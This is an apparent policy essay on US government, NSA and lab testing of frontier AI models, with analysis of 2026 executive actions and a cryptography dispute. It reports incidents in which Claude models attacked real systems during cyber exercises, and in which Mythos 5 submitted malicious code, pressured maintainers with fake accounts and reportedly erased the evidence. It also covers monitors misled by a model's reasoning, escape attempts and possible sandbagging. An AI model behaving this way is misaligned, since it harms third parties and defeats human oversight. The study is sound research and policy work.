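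An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after repeatedly trying to abandon the task.

At first Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about their surroundings. By September it had changed its mind and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote as evidence of what Claude believed.

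The best evidence for this change of view comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 record. Researchers took the outputs the model had received and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's steps clearly described the system as real.

The researchers then edited the record just before the point where the model committed to the PyPI plan, to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package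 in 22% of replays.

A model that was merely misinformed should have become more cautious as evidence accumulated. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the replays, which is that they start partway through a run, so the model may partly be continuing what it had already begun. In another test, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

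Anthropic found no evidence that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It regards the incidents as more serious examples of known failings, not a new kind of misalignment. METR has agreed to investigate them independently.

The finding about concealment does not extend to a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project to accept it. The Record reported that when someone noticed the malware, the model rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence.

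*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

Claude did "the wrong thing", in Nakasone's phrase, but nobody had stolen, corrupted or disabled it. The definition covers protecting AI systems, and here the AI systems were the attackers. The security company that leaked its credentials suffered an ordinary breach of confidentiality, but not a failure of AI security as the centre defines it. The April 2026 guidance on agents comes closer to covering this case, since it includes harmful behaviour by the agents themselves.

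### Apollo Research's case for overlap

Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour, sees more common ground between the two fields. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) is a preliminary reading of the defence act, published on 12 December, after the House had passed the act but before the Senate had. Apollo argues that attackers can induce misalignment, either by deliberately designing a misaligned model or by poisoning training data. If the armed forces came to depend on such a model, people could lose control of it.

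This is a good reason to treat some misalignment as a security problem. It does not apply to a model that develops the same goal on its own, because there is no attacker to keep out. For that case, Apollo Research argues more broadly that the act also supports models that reliably do what they should and that people can switch off if they do not.

Very little of this draws on section 6601, the only one of the seven provisions that gives the AISC a task. For protection against induced misalignment, Apollo relies on sections 1512 and 1513, which require the defence department to write a cybersecurity policy for its AI and to develop standards against threats such as poisoning and malicious insiders. The ability to override AI comes from section 1535, which sets up a committee to plan for much more advanced systems. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set standards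 for testing models, including testing their trustworthiness.

Apollo groups section 6601 with sections 1535 and 6603 when it discusses reliability and human control, but the specific language it cites comes from sections 1535 and 6603. Because sabotage by a hostile state falls under section 6601, guidance under that section could cover a model that a foreign government had poisoned, but not one that went wrong in ordinary training.

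The other sections may also achieve less than Apollo hopes. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the section 1513 standards will become requirements in relevant procurement contracts, which should give them some force. But the department's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus therefore suspects that the department will apply its framework for assessing AI models, another of Apollo's seven provisions, less cautiously than the law's text implies.

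### Containing a misaligned model

A security specialist could reply that the cause of bad behaviour matters less than whether the model can do any damage. Isolation and limited permissions restrict a misaligned model as well as a hijacked one. McKerchar takes roughly this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, on the website of the security company Sophos. McKerchar had earlier called OpenAI's escape more of a "containment story" than an attacker story, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents.

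The facts largely support this. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that such environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The message analogy also supports this, since a code that detects forgery will detect accidental noise too. The centre's advice on access and monitoring can therefore reduce the harm from misalignment, even though the centre wrote it mainly with attackers in mind.

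But a contained model still has the same tendencies, and containment can fail. It failed in Anthropic's tests because of a configuration error, and OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Isolation also has to be relaxed for the model to be useful. An agent that manages customers' accounts needs access to those accounts, and it can do harm with permissions its owner meant it to have.

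A model's written reasoning can cause monitoring to fail. Anthropic ran one of its AI-based monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

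Alignment work tries to make the model less likely to attempt the harm. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates may not carry over to real use, because the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If the difference is real, though, it comes from the models, since the tests placed the same restrictions on all of them.

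## Has testing frontier models drawn the NSA into safety work?

Since October 2024, American presidents have given the NSA a part in testing frontier models, mainly to find out how well the models can hack. This is safety work in the broad sense, because a criminal or a hostile state could do great damage with a model that hacks well. It has much less to do with alignment than Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and its successors, which measured how the models behaved when they had a chance to do harm.

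### Two memoranda

National Security Memorandum 25, which the White House issued in October 2024, divided the testing between agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the government's main point of contact for AI developers and led the unclassified testing. If a company agreed, the institute would test its model before release for risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy".

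The NSA's task was narrower. It had 120 days to develop, through the AISC, the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up hacking operations "if misused". Like Nakasone's definition of AI security, this task covers only harm from malicious people, but here they use the AI instead of attacking it. The NSA also had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

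The memorandum did direct the NSA and seven other government bodies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness. It suggested interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, as one possible subject. Many alignment researchers work on interpretability. But this instruction was for the NSA as a whole, and the AISC's part in the research programme was to publish guidance on cybersecurity weaknesses in AI. The NSA does not appear to have said publicly what came of the safety research or the classified tests.

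In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

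A month later, on 5 June according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The replacement does not divide testing between the NSA and CAISI or use the word "safety". It mentions the AISC once, as the unit through which the NSA's director should partner with willing companies to help secure their most advanced AI, including against distillation. The partners could share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks and vet staff, much as Nevo had proposed in 2025.

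Another part of the new memorandum does come close to alignment. It requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable" and "controllable", and to prioritise research on both qualities. Steerability means "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue" given objectives, which could serve as a rough definition of alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum also makes the NSA's director partly responsible for drafting standard methods of testing AI for national security.

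An intelligence agency has its own good reasons to want AI that follows orders. But these provisions are about the systems the government uses, and an agency could satisfy them without asking whether a model is safe for everyone else. They also don't specify whose objectives the model should pursue, and a model that obeyed every order from the NSA would be steerable whatever the orders were.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

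Trump had signed the executive order on frontier models three days before the memorandum. In April, Anthropic had announced its Mythos model, which can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. An early draft of the order would have given the government access to such models for 90 days before their release. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

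Under section 3 of the final order, testing proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well AI models can hack.
2. They decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
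3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as those that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

The order does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models have passed it, or both. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

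The White House added that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The clause prevents officials from treating section 3 as a licensing law, but it does not stop them from restricting a model under another law.

The benchmark measures a model's abilities but not how it tends to behave. Two models that solve the same number of hacking problems would earn the same score, even if one stayed inside the test environment and the other broke into a real company whenever it got stuck. The method also relies on the model trying its best. A model that hid its abilities might stay below the threshold, and the testers would have to investigate its behaviour to find out.

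A hacking test can still reveal misalignment by accident, as tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did. NSA testers might notice similar behaviour, and 30 days would give them time to examine it, but the order does not direct them to look for it. The order also allows the government to withhold its assessments from developers, who are best placed to fix a misaligned model.

The order does not mention the AISC. The center would be a natural place for the benchmark, since the 2024 memorandum gave it nearly the same job, but neither officials nor journalists seem to have identified which part of the NSA does the testing. The roles of the NSA and the Commerce Department have changed more visibly. In 2024 the Commerce Department led the testing of commercial models and the NSA added a specialised test. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director makes the main decision, and the Commerce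 Department is one of several bodies the organisers consult.

### How voluntary the system is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it had to switch both models off for everyone. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). It lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

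OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. The company said openly that the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was voluntary "in name only". The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its evidence is strongest on the pressure on the companies, but does not show what part the NSA played in either decision. In August, the senators were still asking which agencies made such decisions.

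On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to developers but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but Axios' sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. If they are right, the framework may be broader than the order, which is only about hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy and did not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are.

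The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some of the most capable come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to volunteer for an American test. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But that does not explain why American open models are exempt too. Testing before release matters especially for open models, because a developer cannot recall them once they are out, just as it cannot recall stolen weights. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

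Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Taken literally, this goes well beyond the order, under which developers offer only models above the threshold. But "access" could also mean using a company's normal service, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out, and the June memorandum tells national security agencies to obtain the best commercial models without delay. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the voluntary programme was running yet.

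In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group soon told AI laboratories to report incidents in which their models went rogue (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Such reports would cover models' behaviour, which the NSA's benchmark does not measure. Clayton oversees the NSA along with the other intelligence agencies, but the request is not evidence that the NSA itself investigates such behaviour.

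### The cryptography dispute

The NSA's influence over the companies became much more visible in December 2026. On 2 December the agency warned that some of the cryptography in common use was weaker than experts had believed, and urged a faster move to "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

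The statement does not mention a pause in research; reports of one come from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause work that could help break encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the results. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

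The same two people said the NSA is considering further rules, under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters's questions.

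OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released on 6 December that encryption is a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, and that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to choose who sees such work and when. His comments support the reports that officials have been directing the research to some extent, but he did not confirm the details of a pause.

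VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, an arrangement resembling "a secret regulatory regime". He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not say which models, what was wrong with them or who had told him. They may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models that the government restricted in June, in which case the claim is less new than it sounds. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated the report but noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

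If the administration has rejected models, it has gone further than the June order, which lets the government examine a model but doesn't let anyone block its release. Officials might have relied on export controls or simply asked, as they did with GPT-5.6. The request to pause research is harder to compare with the order, because section 3 covers access to models before release, not a company's internal experiments. A company can legally refuse a request, but after June it might hesitate to do so.

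The reported reasons for the pause were officials' worries about a dangerous capability and about theft, both of which fit the NSA's usual work. No reported reason involves a model pursuing its own goals.

### Arguments for and against the NSA's role

A test of hacking ability is only as good as its designers' knowledge of hacking, and the NSA knows a great deal that it cannot share with companies. It can compare a model with the real methods of foreign intelligence services and test it on unpublished software flaws. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to train models to do well, or badly, on those problems. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to do this for the best models, though he does not mention the expertise at CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories. The December warning also counts in the NSA's favour, because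 it made public weaknesses that a code-breaking agency might have preferred to keep to itself.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected in June that a developer can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result. He also wrote that a developer can decline the program but not the label. The label has no automatic legal effect under the order, but customers and officials might treat a labelled model differently. The five senators therefore asked the administration how a company could submit evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

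The government's other testing body, CAISI, is also publishing less. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked that CAISI be free to keep testing and to publish where possible. CAISI's public evaluations had described serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outside researchers can check and build on published findings like these, but not on a classified score. In August the White House was still deciding what part CAISI's parent body would play in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

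The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA might therefore want to use a model that scores high on the benchmark as well as assess the danger it poses. The June order allows for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public cannot see whether the framework contains any. The reported plan for a first look at code-breaking results would make the conflict worse, since the NSA could learn of a weakness before the people who need to fix it.

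Restrictions on research may also be ineffective. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' anonymous sources similarly noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A delay could still be worthwhile if it gave banks and governments time to change their encryption, depending on how quickly they did so and whether the results would otherwise have leaked.

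The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the NSA in charge. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Under the first change, the defence department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Under the second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

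The research centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they work under defence department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. They could still catch technical errors, which is the proposal's main purpose. Neither fix would by itself make the benchmark measure a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

Alignment researchers have said little publicly about the NSA's role. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, a user called interstice (2026) reposted VandeHei's article the day it appeared and singled out its claim about rejected models as the most interesting. The post, which drew no immediate comments, attributed the rejections to the NSA, whereas VandeHei had attributed them to the administration.

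The senators paid more attention to misalignment. They opened their August letter with OpenAI's escaped models and said they supported action against "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves". Their nine questions covered standards, legal powers, appeals and competition with China, but not whether any agency was testing models for misalignment.
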